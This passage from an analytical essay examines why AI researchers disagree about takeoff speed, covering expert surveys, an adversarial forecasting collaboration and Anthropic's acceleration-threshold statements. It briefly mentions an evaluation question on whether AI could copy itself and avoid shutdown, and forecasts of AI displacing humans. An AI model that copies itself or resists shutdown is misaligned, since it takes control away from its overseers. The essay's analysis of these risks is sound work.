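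Criticism of the survey has focused on extinction too, but much of it applies to takeoff. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist. The takeoff questions make the same assumption, so respondents were estimating the chance of a takeoff if HLMI is built, not the overall chance. For example, a researcher who sees a 50 percent chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10 percent chance of a two-year takeoff if someone does, puts the overall chance of such a takeoff at 5 percent.

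Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He thought the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey mostly reached junior people and those keen to be heard. Junior people may well be overrepresented, but Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI.

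Other critics questioned the survey's funding. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against such a threat. AI Impacts later added that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Easy funding is less reassuring than the team intends, since donors may be generous because they like the results. A better defense is that the main questions have hardly changed since 2016, which leaves little room to adjust them to suit donors.

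AI researchers can also look much less worried when asked a different question. According to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British responsible-AI program RAI, only 3 percent of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first, at 11 percent. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts findings, because a researcher can believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or misinformation this year.

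### Who agreed to be interviewed

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers for interviews, and 25 (about 14 percent) accepted. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

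All of these routes favor people who already take self-improving AI seriously, so it is unsurprising that hardly any participants dismissed it and most considered it a severe risk. Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them and by contacting authors who had criticized the idea of an explosion.

Recruitment could also have exaggerated the gap between labs and universities. If the interviewers found lab staff mainly through safety contacts and academics mainly through published papers, the two samples would differ even if the full populations did not. The list of participants gives each person's job but not how they were found, so readers can't check whether this happened.

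### When skeptics and worried experts talked for eight weeks

If two groups disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, exchanging evidence should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, tested this in April and May 2023 and described the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried group, all of whom were experts. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

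The skeptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and on video calls, and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovered.

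| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end. The discussion accounted for little of even that small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

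The last two rows of the table matter more for takeoff. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most intellectual work this century, but their predicted dates for AI becoming the world's dominant force were 405 years apart. They disagreed mainly about what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, which is also the main disagreement between theorists and skeptical engineers.

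Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also found no near-term event that would settle the disagreement. Their best question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5 percent.

Skeptics seemed to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Selection could matter most here, because people who are comfortable with long chains of reasoning may be drawn to AI safety, while people who start from how often things have happened before may do well in forecasting contests. The two communities would then think differently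 before either had looked at any evidence about AI.

Each group also listed its own peers' opinions among the things that would change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute thought participants were more likely to be treating a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to be following the crowd. That can be reasonable for each person and still slow the whole group down if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first.

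*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The organizers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how far apart ordinary engineers and theorists are. The participants also argued before anyone could point to measurements of AI speeding up AI research. By contrast, METR's staff did change their minds in 2026 after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Perhaps people revise their views in response to new measurements but not to arguments they have mostly heard before.

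### What each group stands to gain

| Group | Whose money or approval it needs | Forecasts this rewards | Pressure in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-lab staff | Investors | Fast progress, arriving soon | Talk of danger invites regulation |
| Academic researchers | Reviewers and grant committees | Caution about bold claims | A booming field attracts grants and students |
| Safety organizations | Donors who worry about AI | Fast and dangerous progress | Missed dates damage credibility |
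| Chip companies | Customers who build data centers | Long growth that needs more chips | Claims about demand that prove false hurt future sales |
| Superforecasters | Clients who pay for accuracy | Small departures from past trends | Excessive caution also lowers their scores |

A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must therefore manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. Some of the more skeptical interviewees thought this encourages labs to promise too much.

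A professor said that academics work in a culture of skepticism, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Decades of broken promises about AI have strengthened that skepticism. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A lab researcher had the impression that academics fear losing funding if they talk about it.

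At the labs, by contrast, managers encourage such conversations, and even staff who don't believe in AGI take part. One lab researcher was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. Staff may be learning from these conversations, since people who often discuss a question may understand it better. They may also be conforming, because junior employees soon discover which opinions the leaders hold. Participants in both places said their colleagues mostly agreed with them.

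Commercial pressure doesn't always lead companies to talk about an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies need revenue as much as American labs do, but the professor in China whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought the Chinese companies cared mainly about applications. If he is right, something besides the need for revenue must also shape the American labs' outlook, such as their founders' beliefs or the staff they attract.

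Theorists have incentives too, though usually smaller ones. A safety organization that said AI would improve slowly and harmlessly would have trouble persuading donors to keep funding it. This pressure may affect its choice of questions more than its answers. If a group funds ten studies of how an intelligence explosion might happen and one of why it might not, the resulting literature will be lopsided even if every study is honest.

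In the hardware argument, Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu both have forecasts that make their own specialties look important. Dettmers predicts that better chips will stop arriving, which would make his methods for running models on cheap chips matter more. Fu thinks companies waste chip capacity, and his team writes the kind of software that could recover it. Incentives could explain this pattern, but so could people's tendency to choose specialties they already think are important, or what each man learned from his work.

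### Statements that cost more

Comparing statements that carry little risk for the speaker with statements that carry more can help detect exaggeration. A chief executive can praise next year's model in an interview and face few consequences if it disappoints. Company leaders have publicly predicted advances somewhat earlier than they happened, as we would expect from simple hype, but only by a year or less.

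Anonymous interviews remove much of the reward for hype. Field and colleagues hid participants' names and employers, so the academics no longer had to fear ridicule, yet the gap between labs and universities still appeared. Neither side, then, seems to be just repeating a public position. But anonymity doesn't remove sincere bias. An engineer with valuable shares may come to believe claims that raise their value, and will then repeat those claims in private.

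Bets should be a better test, but they are rare, and the Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned reputation more than money.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing and had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company that only pretended to expect rapid growth would be foolish to sign such contracts. But the contracts would also make sense if Anthropic expected many more customers and no intelligence explosion, so they are weak evidence about takeoff.

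Investors can sue over false statements in securities filings. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, to the US regulator on October 26. Companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk in such a document, because a warning protects them if something goes wrong. A warning about runaway AI therefore carries less legal risk than a promise about profits.

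In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. If he is right, the company presents the speed of progress as an attraction and leaves the possible consequences vague, as one would expect from a business seeking investors.

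### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's statements about the threshold changed within a few months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the November documents, and Brinsa describes the August ones.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
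|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, though more than 2 seemed plausible |
| Early November | First amendment to the share filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold |
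| November 9 | Report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the share filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the report from the day before, because that report covered a single model and the filing concerned where the company's research was heading. The policy allows either kind of evidence.

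METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the August report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic chose the lower description of its progress, although its private figures would have supported a bolder one. It then withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, some of which might have impressed investors. Simple hype does not explain these choices, because a company that exaggerated its progress whenever it could would have announced a doubling in August, two months before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

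The November filing fits the hype explanation better, since a claim about future models is hard to check and the filing's readers are potential shareholders. Even so, Anthropic made the claim five days after METR published its own estimate, and one day after denying that its newest model met the threshold. The publicity was also mixed, since AP (2026) reported METR's finding amid calls for a slowdown.

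Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and asked the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too. The company has therefore given up little so far by making the request, and an industry-wide limit might protect companies that are already ahead.

A more complicated account of incentives can explain both August and November. In August, Anthropic had a reason to stay just below the threshold in its own safety policy, because crossing it would invite awkward questions. By November, an outside review and the legal duty to inform investors had made it riskier to say nothing. This account may be true, but because it fits both an understatement and a bold claim, it would have been little use for predicting either. Caution is a simpler explanation for August,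 since a central estimate just under two is still less than two. The motive for the redactions is also unclear. Anthropic says it made them to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible for a company in a close race, but outsiders can't check this.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Selection, learning and incentives would each lead lab staff to expect faster progress than academics do, so another survey that found this gap would do little to show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what they predict about people who change jobs, staff in different roles at the same lab, and what people say anonymously.

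| Comparison | If selection is the cause | If learning is the cause | If incentives are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after joining a lab | They already expect fast progress before joining | Their forecasts change after they see the lab's models | Their forecasts change as their pay comes to depend on the lab |
| The same people after leaving | Little change | Little change at first, then their knowledge goes out of date | Forecasts drift back, especially once they sell their shares |
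| Researchers and other staff at one lab | Similar views if both groups chose the lab for its mission | Researchers with access to new models stand out | Staff with the most shares stand out |
| Anonymous and public answers | The same | The same | Public answers suit the employer better |

No published study tracks AI researchers' takeoff forecasts as they change employers. Field and colleagues interviewed the four former lab researchers only once. A few careers are public, but they support different conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo was studying explosive economic growth before he worked at OpenAI and still expected an explosion after he left, which looks like selection. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and expects AGI to take a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, could eventually provide better evidence, because the institute questions the same people repeatedly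 and some of them will change jobs.

Surveys that compare respondents by type of employer use broad categories. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that academic and industry researchers both gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Industry respondents were slightly more optimistic about good outcomes. This suggests that working for a company does not by itself change opinion much. But "industry" includes everyone from OpenAI to a bank's data team, and the questions were about how good or bad the outcome would be, not how fast AI would improve. No published survey compares research staff, sales staff and engineers within one frontier lab.

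Field and colleagues concealed the identities of the people they interviewed, so nobody else can compare those answers with what the same people say in public. A lab or an outside survey firm could test fairly cheaply whether anonymity changes people's answers. It could ask employees for the probability of a takeoff within two years of HLMI, telling a random half that it would publish their answers under their names and promising the rest anonymity. Universities could run the same test to find out how many academics keep quiet about an intelligence explosion because they fear ridicule and how many don't expect one.
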